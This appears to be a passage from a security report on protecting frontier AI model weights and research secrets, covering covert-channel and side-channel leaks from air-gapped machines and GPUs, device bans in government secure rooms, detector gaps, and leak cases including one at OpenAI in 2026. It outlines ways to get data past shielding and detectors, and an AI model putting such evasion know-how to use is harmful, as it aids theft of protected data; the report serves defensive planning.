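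Horvath and colleagues also recorded an RTX 4090, a gaming graphics card, from 1 metre away and through glass. The card was running Llama 3.2 1B, a language model with about a billion weights. They tried to find one weight in each of three parts of the model, assuming they already knew the seven weights before it. After 2 million recordings, the correct value ranked first among 5,106 candidates in one part, fifth in another and twelfth in the third. They conclude that the leak is real but exploiting it at a distance is not yet practical.

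The attack would be easier against a company that had adapted a public model by changing only a small share of its weights, because a thief could download the rest. That advantage disappears with a frontier model whose weights are all secret.

Researchers at NC State University read a model's architecture from a TPU, a type of AI chip designed by Google, by putting a probe on top of the chip. They needed access to the chip while it was running and a second device of the same kind for comparison. To do this in a data centre, an attacker would first have to get past the guards.

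A data centre is also a noisier target than most of this test hardware. A frontier model there runs on many chips, in metal racks next to other machines doing similar work, and an eavesdropper would have to separate their signals. A researcher's office with one powerful GPU under the desk is much closer to what Xiao and colleagues tested.

### How realistic the attacks are

Sceptics can point out that an attacker who has malware on an isolated computer usually has an easier way to get data out than a covert channel. SC Media's *New TrojPix technique uses screen pixels to exfiltrate data from air-gapped computers* (2026) notes that known attacks on air-gapped systems often use USB drives, and a drive that brought in the malware can also carry out the data. An insider with a phone has even less need for a covert channel, because photographing the screen is simpler.

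The laboratory conditions also favour the attacker. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure error rates systematically, and that they had to place the antenna against the USB cable to pick up the radio signal from their computer. Other results depend on a clear view or on a speaker that a company could remove. Most of the channels that Zhang and colleagues compared work only within 10 metres.

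Isolated networks do get infected. Guri counts more than 25 reported pieces of malware aimed at highly secured or air-gapped networks, including Stuxnet, which targeted nuclear facilities. Nevo, drawing on RAND's work, lists compromised suppliers, bribed or extorted employees and planted portable devices among the threats to AI systems, alongside leaked emissions. The price of a radio receiver would probably not deter a state that can arrange any of the first three for a top-priority operation.

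The record of USB attacks is also weaker evidence than it first appears, because it comes largely from networks where people could plug in drives. If a company fills its USB ports with epoxy, as RAND recommends at SL4, attackers will need another way to get data out. Investigators are also more likely to find malware on a drive than to notice a radio signal that ended months ago. This doesn't show that spies use covert channels, but it makes the absence of such channels from the record less reassuring.

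Covert channels help an insider most in stealing encryption keys. An employee can photograph a diagram, but a key normally never appears on a screen. Malware could read the key from memory and send it to a watch in seconds. The SL5 Standard would prevent this theft by requiring AI chips to keep their keys where the host computer cannot read them.

The sceptical case is fairly strong for a company that expects attacks only from criminals, who can look for an easier victim. It is weaker against states, and TrojPix has weakened it further because the attack works from outside the building and needs only ordinary user rights. The argument about malware does not apply to side channels. A better objection to the side-channel threat is that nobody has come close to extracting a large model's weights from a distance.

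### Bans, shielding and distance

A ban on personal devices removes the receiver in several of these attacks. Without phones and watches in the room, AirHopper and the smartwatch attack fail, nobody can charge a phone from a protected computer, and there is no phone to record typing. Guri recommends such bans but warns that people may try to evade them, that monitoring takes resources and that a blanket ban may hurt productivity.

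Removing equipment avoids the need for daily enforcement, but it rarely closes a channel completely. Removing loudspeakers stops the smartwatch attack as Guri built it, but *PIXHELL Attack* (2024) describes how to produce sound from the pixels of a screen, and fans and hard drives make noise too. Removing microphones leaves a similar gap, because an earlier attack described by Choi and colleagues uses speakers or headphones as microphones. The experiment with screen brightness is one reason to apply the SL5 Standard's camera ban to security cameras too, since an attacker who controlled one could read data from the screens in its view.

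Rules about employees' belongings don't affect a receiver in the next building. TrojPix, TEMPEST-LoRa, InjectEave and the attack on GPU architecture can all work from outside the room, and shielding is the direct remedy. Guri found that copper foil effectively blocked the memory signal, and Horvath and colleagues expect metal shielding to solve the leak they measured at a distance. Even moderate shielding greatly shortens the range. Radio power in open space falls with the square of distance, so a loss of 40 decibels cuts the range a hundredfold, from 208 metres to about 2. The SL5 Standard requires far more than 40 decibels for its racks.

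Data can still leave a shielded room. *ODINI* showed that magnetic fields can carry data out of a Faraday cage, a metal enclosure that blocks radio waves, although Zhang and colleagues list the method's range as only 1 metre. *Mind The Gap* (2024) describes PowerHammer, which sends data along the building's power lines, so the electricity supply needs protection too. A shielded room also still needs a ban on phones, because a phone inside can pick up the signal and store it until its owner leaves. Shielding each computer would keep radio signals from reaching receivers inside or outside the room, but Guri considers this too costly for wide use.

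Keeping receivers at a distance is cheaper where a company has the space. The title of *COVID-bit* (2022) recommends staying at least 2 metres from an air-gapped computer, and Guri suggests keeping radio receivers several metres away. Either distance would defeat the magnetic attack, but not an attack whose signal travels 208 metres, and few companies with city offices control that much land around them.

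For that signal, SC Media suggests replacing the video cable with a fibre-optic one, which carries light instead of electric current. This would remove the fastest covert channel in the table without changing how anyone works. It would not reduce emissions from memory chips or GPUs, which a company cannot easily replace with parts that emit less. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) found that data-centre standards rarely recommend sufficient controls on emissions outside classified settings, so a company that follows them may not address the problem. Nevo wants the US government to help manufacturers build emission controls into standard hardware, partly by releasing technology it has so far withheld.

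## Devices barred from and admitted to government secure rooms

The SL5 Standard takes most of its building rules from SCIFs, for which the US government has also published device rules. *ICD 705*, a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the American intelligence agencies, requires agencies to accredit every SCIF before anyone uses it. The practical rules are in the National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Technical Specifications for Construction and Management of Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2021). That version still applies, although the Center plans to revise it. In May 2026 the Center withdrew a planning requirement that contractors had used to schedule upgrades by 2028, according to *ICD 705 POA&M Rescission* (2026), an article from the property consultancy Cushman & Wakefield.

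### Through the door of a SCIF

Anyone entering a SCIF must leave phones, smartwatches and wireless earphones outside unless an official has approved them in advance. The Center's chapter on portable devices does not prescribe lockers or any other storage, so each site has to choose where to store the devices. The location matters because a phone in a locker can still pick up sound. SCIF walls must make normal speech unintelligible to the unaided ear outside, but the Center does not intend this soundproofing to defeat deliberate interception with equipment. Lockers fixed to the SCIF's wall would put many microphones right beside the room, so a careful site would place the lockers further away.

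The Center prefers that someone inside recognise the person entering. Where nobody can watch the entrance, an automated system must check any two of a badge, a code of at least four digits, and a physical feature such as a fingerprint. The system may admit at most one unauthorised person in 10,000. These checks establish who is entering but would not reveal a phone in a pocket. The Center lists electronic detection equipment as optional.

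The Accrediting Official, who certifies the room, also decides which devices may enter it. The official assesses each device's risk and may admit it only if the risk is low or protective measures can make it low. For a radio transmitter, the work must also require the device, and a TEMPEST specialist takes part in the decision.

| Risk | What the device can do | Examples | Route into the room |
|---|---|---|---|
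| Low | Neither record nor transmit | Calculators, receive-only radios, infrared mice | The official may admit it as it is |
| Medium | Record or transmit, but someone can physically disable the feature | Voice-only mobile phones, tablets, devices with microphones | Measures must first reduce the risk to low |
| High | Record or transmit, with no simple way to make it safe | Smartphones, cameras, anything with Wi-Fi or Bluetooth | Government or contractor equipment only, for official business, after measures reduce the risk to low |

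The list's examples are dated. Few people still carry a voice-only phone, and nearly everything an AI researcher owns would fall into the high-risk group. In practice, admission depends heavily on who owns the device, since an employer's laptop can be admitted but an employee's own smartphone almost never can.

Anyone who gets approval must take annual training and sign an agreement that lets the government seize the device and examine its contents. The government accepts no liability for damage or lost data. Permission from one agency does not count in another agency's rooms. A device that its owner took abroad and left unattended can never be brought back into a SCIF. An AI company could easily copy this rule for laptops that employees take to conferences.

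The Center's device chapter has no procedure for a phone that someone forgot to take out of a jacket. The seizure agreement covers only people who asked for approval, so each agency has to decide what happens to the phone and its owner.

### The NIST rule on mobile devices

NIST's catalogue, the source of the SL5 Standard's ban on conference equipment, also forbids the use of unclassified mobile devices, such as phones, in any facility with systems that handle classified information. The exception is when the authorizing official, the manager who accepts the risk of running those systems, specifically permits it. CSF Tools' *AC-19(4): Restrictions for Classified Information* reproduces the text of the control.

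The owner of a permitted device may not connect it to a classified system, and needs further approval to connect it to an unclassified one. The owner also may not use the device's modem or wireless connections. Security staff may inspect the device at random, and if they find classified information on it, they follow the organisation's incident-handling policy. NIST lets the organisation decide what that policy says, including whether the device is returned to its owner.

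These conditions cover connections much better than recording. A phone in flight mode could meet the wireless condition and still record an entire meeting, because AC-19(4) does not mention cameras or microphones. A random inspection might find the recording, but only if it took place before the owner left. An official can add stricter conditions or refuse permission. None of NIST's standard baselines includes the control, so an AI company following one would have to add it separately.

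### Hearing aids, insulin pumps and heart monitors

Some medical devices, such as pacemakers, cannot be left outside a secure room. ODNI rules from 2005 exempted pacemakers and hearing aids from the device ban with written approval. James Clapper, then director of national intelligence, told a Washington audience that he needed a security waiver to wear his Bluetooth hearing aids to work, GantNews reported.

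Medical devices then gained radios and memory faster than the rules changed. Chen, O'Donnell and colleagues argued this about implants in *An Invisible Insider Threat* (2020). There are also too many products for a simple list to be practical. ATARC's *How to Enable the Secure Workforce of the Future* (2024), a working-group paper for officials who handle these requests, counts more than 6,000 types of electronic medical device in a US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) database.

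The current rule is ODNI's *ICD 124 Electronic Medical Devices*, which dates from April 2024 and applies to all US government SCIFs. It covers FDA-cleared or FDA-approved devices that can collect, store, send or receive data. Hearing aids, insulin pumps and heart monitors with radios go through the same individual review, and agencies must make "every reasonable effort" to admit them.

The wearer must apply before first bringing the device in. At least two officials review the request, including one from security and one who understands accessibility. They consider the effect on the wearer and on the agency's work, the device's capabilities, the room's existing protection, approvals by other agencies, and any measures that would make the device acceptable. They must answer within 30 calendar days, and faster in urgent cases such as surgery. An approval normally lasts at least a year. Other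 agencies should accept it where practical, unlike an approval for an ordinary phone.

Agencies can still refuse a device if they cannot reduce the risk enough and no senior official will accept what remains. They must then explain the refusal in writing, in terms a reasonable person without technical training can understand, and provide an unclassified explanation that the wearer can show a doctor. The wearer may appeal once, to someone from an office that took no part in the first decision, and must get an answer within 15 days. The two rounds of review could take a month and a half.

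The Rehabilitation Act of 1973 also requires federal agencies to make reasonable accommodations for employees with disabilities, unless this would cause undue hardship. The law does not guarantee entry for a particular device, so an employee whose device is refused might get a different one or work that can be done elsewhere. The Americans with Disabilities Act places a similar duty on private employers, so an AI company that adopted the SL5 Standard would need a procedure for medical devices, even though the draft standard does not contain one.

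Waiting for approval would also disrupt work more at such a company than at many agencies. At Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons, employees whose medical devices have Bluetooth, Wi-Fi or a microphone need a technical evaluation before entering restricted areas. Until they get approval, they and their managers must find a workspace and tasks outside those areas, according to LANL's *MedPED Overview* (2025). An AI researcher kept out of Red Zones would have few useful tasks to do elsewhere.

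Some rules are stricter than ICD 124. Sandia National Laboratories' *Medically Necessary Devices* bars from restricted areas any medical device that can record or transmit audio or video, unless those functions can be disabled. Sandia also excludes optional accessories that pair with a necessary device. An employee whose glucose monitor shows its readings on a phone might therefore need a separate reader.

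Even an approved heart monitor that alerts a clinic through the mobile network could stop doing so inside a shielded room. ICD 124 requires agencies to mark areas that may interfere with medical devices, and a company that built shielded offices would have to do the same.

### How the NSA came to admit a Bluetooth hearing aid

The National Security Agency (NSA) spent about four years on one hearing-aid feature, two-way audio. NSA's *Agency, Audiologist Solve Hearing Aid Security Concern* (2024) explains that the agency did not consider older models a threat because they could receive sound over Bluetooth but not send it. In 2019 manufacturers began adding two-way audio for phone calls. The NSA's security staff tested the new models and concluded that each would bring a wireless microphone into a secure room (SCIF).

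Employees were repeatedly refused permission to wear hearing aids in secure rooms. Some of them listened to and translated recordings, which they could not do without hearing aids. One employee had upgraded to a new model and realised that it needed approval only when a colleague asked about the process. An audiologist at the Walter Reed military hospital noticed that patients were returning new hearing aids because they couldn't wear them at work.

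The audiologist knew the six main hearing-aid manufacturers, and one of the largest offered software that let an audiologist, but not the wearer, switch off two-way audio while leaving one-way streaming on. NSA researchers tested hearing aids and wrote vulnerability reports for the agency's leaders, who announced in early 2023 that this company's Bluetooth models could enter SCIFs after individual approval.

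The NSA thus accepted a hearing aid that still had a working radio and a function disabled by software. The same hearing aid would fail the SL5 Standard if "physically removed or disabled" means a permanent hardware change. The NSA had weighed the weaker protection of a software setting against losing skilled employees, and an AI company with a deaf researcher would face the same choice. The company would probably lack the NSA's testing laboratory, but it could ask manufacturers for the same setting.

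Critics of the rule doubt that guards can learn much from an approval on file about the device at the door. Bastille's *The Threat Inside the Hearing Aid* (2026) points out that a guard who sees an approval letter cannot tell whether the hearing aid is the one the agency assessed or whether it runs the same software. One manufacturer's update raised a model's Bluetooth range from 30 to 60 feet. Bastille recommends radio monitoring, which it sells, but the update problem is real. ICD 124 requires a new request when a device's capabilities change, and a wearer may not know that an update changed them. Bastille is most worried about older SCIFs with incomplete shielding. A fully shielded office would contain much of the signal.

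It is hard to judge how well the system works for employees. In August 2024 Senators Peter Welch and Bob Casey proposed an amendment to a defence bill under which agencies would record every approval and refusal and the intelligence community would publish approval rates (Congressional Record, *CLEARED Act of 2024*, 2024). Private companies could also have used a public database to avoid testing the same devices again.

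The future of ICD 124 is uncertain. ODNI's *ICD 505 Artificial Intelligence* (2025) records that presidential orders in January 2025 repealed one of the authorities ICD 124 cites, an order on diversity and accessibility. ICD 124 also puts the intelligence community's diversity chief in charge of the policy. A list kept by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) marks a neighbouring directive on gender identity as withdrawn, but not ICD 124. ODNI's *Intelligence Community Directives*, an archived page, still includes ICD 124, with a notice that policies are under review. The duty to accommodate employees does not depend on the directive, because the Rehabilitation Act is a statute.

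### Fitness trackers and smart glasses

Under ICD 124, a fitness tracker is not a medical device. An agency may still approve one as a disability accommodation, or if a licensed medical provider recommends it in writing, but other agencies do not have to accept that approval.

In 2016 an Air Force memo allowed fitness trackers around information classified up to Secret. But Neumann (2016), in *Fitness/Activity Trackers are Not Authorized to be Worn in Classified Areas*, reported that the commander of one Air National Guard wing kept the ban because the commander thought the risks outweighed the benefits. By 2026, according to DefenseScoop, the US military broadly prohibited phones, smartwatches and fitness trackers in classified spaces.

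The Air Force also restricts smart glasses outside secure rooms. A memo of 9 January 2026 forbids anyone in uniform to wear glasses with photo, video or AI functions anywhere. Military Times' *Wearing smart glasses in uniform jeopardizes OPSEC, Air Force says* (2026) quotes Dana Thayer, an official at the 104th Fighter Wing, who warned that such glasses can record and store sensitive information without the wearer's knowledge. The wing's commander extended the ban to civilian staff and to members out of uniform, according to DVIDS's *Meta AI Glasses*, a statement from the wing.

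The ban changes little inside classified rooms, since service members already had to leave smart devices outside, as Task & Purpose notes. Its main effect is in canteens, corridors and workshops. A rule that applies only inside the Red Zone would not cover similar places at an AI company, where researchers may talk about their work.

The other services have not followed. Military Times found no explicit ban in the Navy or Marine Corps. However, Marine commanders may prohibit recording devices they consider an unacceptable risk, and sailors in uniform need authorisation to use Bluetooth. The Army was testing Meta's glasses for vehicle repairs. When DefenseScoop asked whether a ban across all the services was coming, the Pentagon did not answer by the deadline.

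### New Zealand's approved radios

New Zealand also bars devices by default, but its manual gives more detail on how to admit one safely. *Radio frequency and infrared devices in secure areas*, part of the New Zealand Information Security Manual (NZISM), requires agencies to keep radio devices out of areas that handle information classified Confidential or higher, unless the Accreditation Authority approves them. The authority may admit radio, infrared and medical devices, provided they cannot communicate or compromise classified information.

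An ordinary phone would have difficulty meeting that condition, but a wireless device with no microphone and a weak signal has a better chance. The manual recommends limiting how far signals travel by reducing transmission power, shielding the building and separating equipment. It also recommends measures to detect active radios.

The manual bases its infrared rules on how the signal travels. Infrared keyboards usually reach 5 to 10 metres, but reflections can carry the signal much further, so agencies have to stop it from leaving through windows. Opaque curtains can be enough for a Secret system. For a Top Secret system, the agency must permanently block infrared at the windows and keep other infrared devices out of the area.

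Governments facing much the same technical risk make different choices, at least in marginal cases such as the infrared mouse. The American specifications class it as low-risk, and an official may admit it without further protection. New Zealand bars it from secure areas unless the authority approves it and the agency takes protective measures.

### Classified data over Wi-Fi

Wireless devices near classified work could expose it, accidentally or on purpose, according to a Defense Department checklist reproduced by STIG Viewer (2020). Yet the NSA publishes a design for sending classified data over Wi-Fi inside controlled spaces. The design is part of the Commercial Solutions for Classified programme, which combines commercial products instead of using equipment built specially for classified data. The current version, 3.2.0, is dated 27 March 2026 (NSA, *Capability Packages*).

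Its central idea is to encrypt the data twice. The defence supplier Curtiss-Wright describes the laptop's ordinary Wi-Fi as providing one layer and a virtual private network (VPN), an encrypted tunnel through another network, as providing the second. Someone who intercepted the signal and broke the Wi-Fi encryption would still have only the VPN's encrypted data. NSA's *Campus Wireless LAN Capability Package Version 2.2 Compliance Checklist* (2019), written for an earlier version of the package, required VPN gateways from an approved list and set rules to keep the components independent. Two layers from one supplier might share a flaw that would let an attacker break both.

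Before an agency can switch on the parts it buys, it needs its own accreditation, must register with the NSA and must receive a signed approval letter, according to an archived copy of NSA's *Capability Packages*. It renews the registration every year, as NSA's *Campus Wireless LAN Registration Form* shows. Separate annexes cover encryption keys, continuous monitoring and the detection of wireless intruders. The approach also has support outside the NSA. ExecutiveGov's *DOW CIO Issues New Instruction for Commercial WLAN Devices & Security* reports that the Department of War, formerly the Defense Department, has issued its own instruction for commercial Wi-Fi that carries classified information.

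Because this double-encrypted design exists, banning every radio is a choice. The design doesn't make personal phones safe, because double encryption protects data sent over the air but doesn't stop a microphone that an employee carries into the room from recording. American and New Zealand rules both bar unapproved personal devices, and this part of the SL5 ban has the most precedent in government practice.

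AI developers still have a good reason to avoid even approved Wi-Fi when protecting model weights, because encrypting the official connection would not stop malware from using the same radio to reach a different network. The SL5 Standard's requirement to use network cables is also only a minor inconvenience for people who work at desks.

The SL5 Standard's ban on video conferencing gives up much more, and it is stricter than the rules for the government rooms on which the standard is modelled. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center expects some SCIFs to contain video-conference rooms and requires better soundproofing for them, so that outsiders can hear even very loud sounds only faintly or not at all. An AI company could likewise permit fixed cameras and microphones that connect Red Zones only to one another, over the encrypted links that the SL5 Standard already allows. An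 attacker who took control of these devices could record the room but would still need a way to get the recording off the isolated network. The company would accept some extra risk to its research secrets so that colleagues in different cities could discuss protected work by video.

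## How the Pentagon looks for forbidden devices

In 2023 the US Defense Department ordered electronic checks for phones and other forbidden devices in its secure rooms. The order followed a leak by Jack Teixeira, an airman in the Massachusetts Air National Guard who had posted hundreds of pages of classified material online. The case is a strange basis for the order, because the published accounts describe him copying text and carrying out paper, not bringing in a phone.

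### The Teixeira leak

Teixeira's job maintaining the classified workstations of an intelligence wing at Otis Air National Guard Base gave him access to a top secret network. He ran hundreds of searches on it that were unrelated to his duties, according to the Department of Justice's *Former Air National Guardsman Sentenced to 15 Years in Prison*. From about January 2022 he typed classified information into Discord, an online chat service. A year later he began posting photographs of documents instead.

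Another Discord user recalled that Teixeira had become worried about being caught transcribing text at work, so he began taking documents home and photographing them there, according to an FBI agent's *Affidavit in Support of an Application for a Criminal Complaint* (Lueckenhoff, 2023). A prosecutor later said that Teixeira had "accessed and printed hundreds of classified documents", Good Morning America reported.

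The Air Force Inspector General's *Unauthorized Disclosure of National Security Information* (2023) found that the unit had no controls for monitoring print jobs, so the documents were easy to print. On nights without an intelligence mission, the three people on Teixeira's crew were the only ones in the secure facility. They mainly watched the air conditioning and answered the phones, but some tasks left one person alone for hours in another part of the building. The SL5 Standard's two-person rule might not have helped, since three authorised people were on site the whole time.

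In September 2022 a colleague saw Teixeira writing on a sticky note while viewing intelligence reports. He was told to shred it, but nobody checked what the note said or whether he had destroyed it. Superiors twice ordered him to stop his research, and in January 2023 a colleague saw him doing it again. Three people who knew they had to report such behaviour deliberately kept the full details from security officials because they feared the officials might "overreact". The inspector general concluded that a proper report could have shortened the leak by several months.

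The Air Force took action against 15 people and relieved the wing's commander, according to its *Results of Investigation into A1C Texiera's Unit following unauthorized disclosure*. Teixeira pleaded guilty to six counts and received 15 years in prison.

### The order and the slow installation

The Department of Defense (2023) responded in April with measures that suited the leak fairly well. They included limiting printing from the top secret network to exceptions and inspecting more people entering and leaving SCIFs.

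The longer review that followed led to a call for electronic detection. In July, PBS's *Pentagon plans to protect classified information with tighter controls after documents leak* reported that Lloyd Austin, then defense secretary, wanted SCIFs monitored to prevent the use of electronic devices inside. In his memo, he called for "appropriate electronic device detection systems and mitigation measures", more controls on removing documents, and officers to monitor users of top secret material.

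The deadline for having working detectors is less clear. In June 2026, more than three years after Teixeira's arrest, Hill Air Force Base in Utah announced that it would buy detectors to comply with a "September 2023" mandate from the defense secretary, according to GovContractFinder's *Wireless Intrusion Detection System* (2026). That date could refer to a follow-up order or to a first deadline. Another summary of the purchase, also titled *Wireless Intrusion Detection System*, gives 13 July 2026 as the target date for the contract.

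US Central Command, which runs American military operations in the Middle East, also sought sensors that month. It wanted 112, along with 192 hours of installation and testing, according to HigherGov's *PRISM Wireless Intrusion Detection System (WIDS)/ IPMS*. The Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), which provides communications for the department, was at an earlier stage, asking suppliers what they could offer for a "potential new requirement", according to HigherGov's *Wireless Intrusion Detection Systems (WIDS) RFI*.

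Townhall's *The Quiet Threat Undermining US Defense From Within* (2025), an opinion piece, called the rollout slow and inconsistent. The trade magazine Military Embedded Systems credited the Pentagon with significant progress, but added that detecting devices outside its own networks was largely new and would need money, planning and time. The purchases in 2026 are consistent with both assessments.

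The department does not appear to have published the total cost or how many rooms have detectors. HigherGov lists an earlier DISA contract worth about $2.66 million, but that also paid for door controls and security cameras. The contract began in June 2022, so at least some detectors were on order before anyone discovered the leak.

### How the sensors find a phone

A wireless intrusion detection system is a set of radio receivers placed around a building and connected by cable to a central computer. When a phone transmits, several receivers pick up the signal at different strengths or at slightly different times. The computer uses these differences to estimate where the phone is, marks the place on a floor plan and alerts the guards.

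DISA wants the receivers to listen continuously between 70 megahertz and 6 gigahertz, a range that covers mobile networks, Bluetooth and most Wi-Fi. The receivers must emit nothing, and the system must work without any wireless or cloud connection, so that the detection equipment doesn't add another radio to the room. The system must also keep records for at least 90 days, which would let investigators look back after an incident. DISA asks for it to work at least 95 per cent of the time, excluding maintenance, which would allow up to 18 days of other downtime a year.

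The obvious gap is that the receivers can't detect a device that isn't transmitting. They miss a phone that is switched off, and also one in flight mode with its Wi-Fi and Bluetooth off, which can still record a meeting. A voice recorder without a radio can stay in the room for weeks. A smartwatch in flight mode could pick up data from an infected computer, as in Guri's experiment, and send it on after its owner had gone home. The receivers' frequency range leaves a smaller gap, because the newest Wi-Fi equipment can also use channels above 6 gigahertz.

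Some systems decode packets, the small units in which wireless devices send data, which stops them from mistaking a faulty machine for a phone. Military Embedded Systems argues that this eliminates false alarms, since only a wireless device could have sent a packet. That is true only if alarms set off by phones outside the room don't count as false. A phone in the corridor, in a locker by the door or on the floor above also sends packets, and guards who keep searching a room for a phone that is next door will soon respond more slowly. DISA therefore wants to be able to draw a boundary on the floor plan and treat devices inside it differently from those outside.

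Approved devices, such as the Bluetooth hearing aids that the NSA now allows, would also set off the alarm unless someone added them to a list of exceptions. An attacker may then be able to avoid the alarm by making another device imitate one on the list.

Radio shielding of the kind the SL5 Standard requires would block most of the signals from phones next door before they reached the receivers. It would also make a smuggled phone transmit less, because a phone normally has to detect a mobile network before transmitting to it. Inside a well-shielded room, the receivers might be able to pick up only the phone's Wi-Fi and Bluetooth signals.

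### Who gets caught

Epiq Solutions, which sells detectors, says the most common intrusion is a personal device that authorised staff bring in, on purpose or by mistake. Defense Advancement's *RF Sensor and Spectrum Monitoring System for US Government* describes a contract for Epiq to develop wireless sensors with the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon's office for adopting commercial technology.

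Detectors are good at catching phones brought in by mistake, because someone who forgets a phone in a jacket has usually left it on. They can also catch an infected phone that is secretly sending out a conversation, since it has to transmit to do so. They are less effective against someone who means to steal secrets, who can switch the phone off first. Detectors are still worthwhile if the main worry is a foreign state listening through an honest employee's phone.

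Advocates of detectors sometimes claim more than the Teixeira case supports. *SCIFs can't protect national security from unauthorized wireless devices*, an opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, cites Teixeira as proof that a single unauthorised device can cause a leak, but the sensors it recommends would not have detected his printouts. Its argument that the government is "rolling the dice" without detectors also appears almost word for word in Townhall, attributed there to a former congressional adviser, so the two articles are weak evidence of wide agreement.

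Older methods cover some of the gaps.

| Method | What it can find | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Lockers and the honour system | Nothing, though lockers make the rule easy to follow | Anyone who forgets or cheats |
| Searches at the door | Phones and recorders, on or off, and paper | Small or well-hidden items, and anyone the guards wave through |
| Physical sweeps of the room | Devices that someone has hidden or left behind | Devices that go home with their owner every evening |
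| Radio detectors | Devices that are transmitting, at any hour | Silent devices and paper |

Only a search on the way out might have found the documents in Teixeira's bag. But searching everyone takes a lot of guards' time. If 300 people each pass through a door four times a day and each search takes 20 seconds, the guards spend almost seven hours a day searching. Random searches take less time and may still deter people, as long as nobody can predict or avoid them.

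Searches also rely on guards and colleagues being willing to challenge people they know. Members of Teixeira's wing told inspectors that people often followed one another through doors without separate checks, and that nobody enforced badge-wearing on the operations floor. Of the 199 people who took part in these sessions, 80 per cent considered their security training ineffective. A radio detector can pick up a phone regardless of who owns it, but a person still has to act on the alarm.

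### The defense secretary's phone

It is harder to act on the alarm when the phone belongs to the person in charge. On 15 March 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth used a personal phone to describe imminent air strikes in Yemen to a group chat on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. The chat had 19 members, including a journalist added by mistake. The Department of Defense Inspector General (2025) found that the message gave aircraft types, launch times and strike times two to four hours before the strikes. Some of this matched an email that Central Command had classified as Secret and sent the night before.

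The inspector general accepted that Hegseth, as head of the department, had the authority to decide what needed classification. But department rules forbid staff to use personal devices for official business or to send non-public information over unapproved apps, whether or not it is classified. The inspector general concluded that Hegseth had broken those rules and created a risk that the mission would fail and pilots would be harmed.

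Hegseth wrote to the inspector general that the message was an "unclassified summary" with no details that would endanger troops or the mission. After the findings came out, he claimed "total exoneration". *Pentagon Inspector General Report Not 'Total Exoneration' for Hegseth* (2025) contrasts that claim with the inspector general's finding of risk.

Hegseth had spent that day monitoring the operation from a temporary SCIF at his home, with two aides. This does not establish that the phone was in the SCIF, because he could have stepped outside to use it. A device detector could have shown whether the phone was inside, if the room had one and someone independent kept its records.

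A 2018 memo bars phones from secure spaces at the Pentagon, including the secretary's suite, unless someone grants an exemption. The inspector general also learned that a military assistant, at Hegseth's request, had the communications team install a system that let Hegseth use his personal phone from inside his office. The phone stayed outside, and a cable connected it to a keyboard, mouse and monitor in the office. Officials said the team installed the system on 27 February 2025 and staff removed it by late April.

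Hegseth confirmed that he had asked for access to the phone, saying he wanted to receive non-official communications more easily during the workday. He called the result a "compliant solution" that maintained proper security, and the communications team also said it met the rules. The inspector general could not determine whether it met them because he could not observe it in use.

The arrangement keeps the phone's microphone and camera out of the room, which is much of the purpose of a ban. But it also puts a keyboard connected to the public phone network on a desk where someone reads secret documents, so anything typed there can be sent out immediately without a forbidden device entering the room. A radio detector in the office would probably have detected nothing, because the phone was outside and connected by a cable. An AI company that barred phones from a room would need to decide whether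 its rule also covers remote access to a phone, since employees who miss their messages are likely to ask for it.

Hegseth declined to be interviewed or to give investigators the phone. They received only some of the messages because others had been automatically deleted, so they relied on the transcript in *The Atlantic* for the rest. The government can seize a device that an employee has approval to bring into a SCIF, but the inspector general had no such authority over the secretary's own phone.

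### What the audits count

DefenseScoop reported that the inspector general made no recommendation specific to Hegseth's use of Signal because he considered it one instance of a department-wide problem. The remedy was better training for senior officials. This looks mild compared with the Air Force's disciplining of 15 people over Teixeira, though their failures were different and a far larger leak followed.

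Some evidence supports the claim of a wider problem. Over five years the inspector general issued seven reports that discussed electronic messaging in violation of department policy. Nine of the 16 recommendations in a 2023 report on mobile apps were still open in December 2025. An earlier investigation found that the director of the Defense Digital Service, a technology unit, had used an unauthorised app for official business and condoned subordinates using it. Five of the director's 11 subordinates described a perception that people used the app to discuss classified or sensitive information.

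These are counts of reports and recommendations about messaging, so they do not show how often people carry phones into secure rooms. The Washington Examiner piece argues that without detectors the government underestimates how often this happens. This is plausible, because without detectors a phone is counted only if somebody notices it. For the same reason, a company's count of violations will probably rise at first after it installs detectors, even if behaviour is improving.

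The audits are more informative about why people break the rules. Air Force staff moving military supplies to Ukraine through Romania sent official information from personal devices. The inspector general attributed this to a lack of classification guidance and of equipment for approved communication. During the Covid-19 pandemic, some staff working from home used unauthorised video apps and their own laptops and phones because their offices had not prepared for remote work. Training would have done little to prevent violations by people who had no permitted way to do their jobs.

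After the Signal affair, congressional negotiators on the 2026 defence bill included a requirement that the department give senior leaders secure mobile phones, CyberScoop reported. According to MeriTalk, these would have encryption, continuous monitoring and a way to disguise the device's identifiers. Officials would have a better alternative to their own phones, but the secure phones would still have to stay outside a secure room unless someone approved them. An AI company might similarly provide a wired desk phone for urgent calls from family and a room down the corridor for all other phone use.

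Better equipment doesn't make staff more willing to enforce the ban against their superiors. Teixeira's colleagues were reluctant to report a junior airman, and a communications team is even less likely to refuse a defense secretary. Hegseth's messages became public because of a mistaken chat invitation, and the leaders of a Senate committee requested the investigation. A private company has no such committee, and under the SL5 Standard its own security officer certifies the rooms. If the ban is to apply to the chief executive too, the officer needs a way to report violations directly to the board or an outside auditor.

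## The recorder found at OpenAI in 2026

On 30 September 2026 OpenAI found an audio recorder in an executive conference room at one of its San Francisco offices. Someone had wrapped it in toilet paper and plugged it into a USB port on the back of the television. On 9 October the FBI arrested one of the company's engineers, Abdulrahman Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi citizen, and OpenAI fired him. He has pleaded not guilty to intercepting oral communications, which carries up to five years in prison, and has not yet been tried.

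### From the discovery to the court

OpenAI and the Justice Department confirm the discovery. The National's *Saudi man suspected of spying on OpenAI released on bond* (2026) identifies the device as a Seeed Studio XIAO ESP32-S3, a thumb-sized circuit board with a microphone, a detachable camera sensor and a memory card. The board sells for $13.99, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI employee arrested for allegedly hiding recording device in executive meeting room* (2026), and OpenAI's security team could not read the card because it was encrypted. OpenAI called the recorder sophisticated, but the hardware is a hobbyist's board, so the sophistication was probably in the software.

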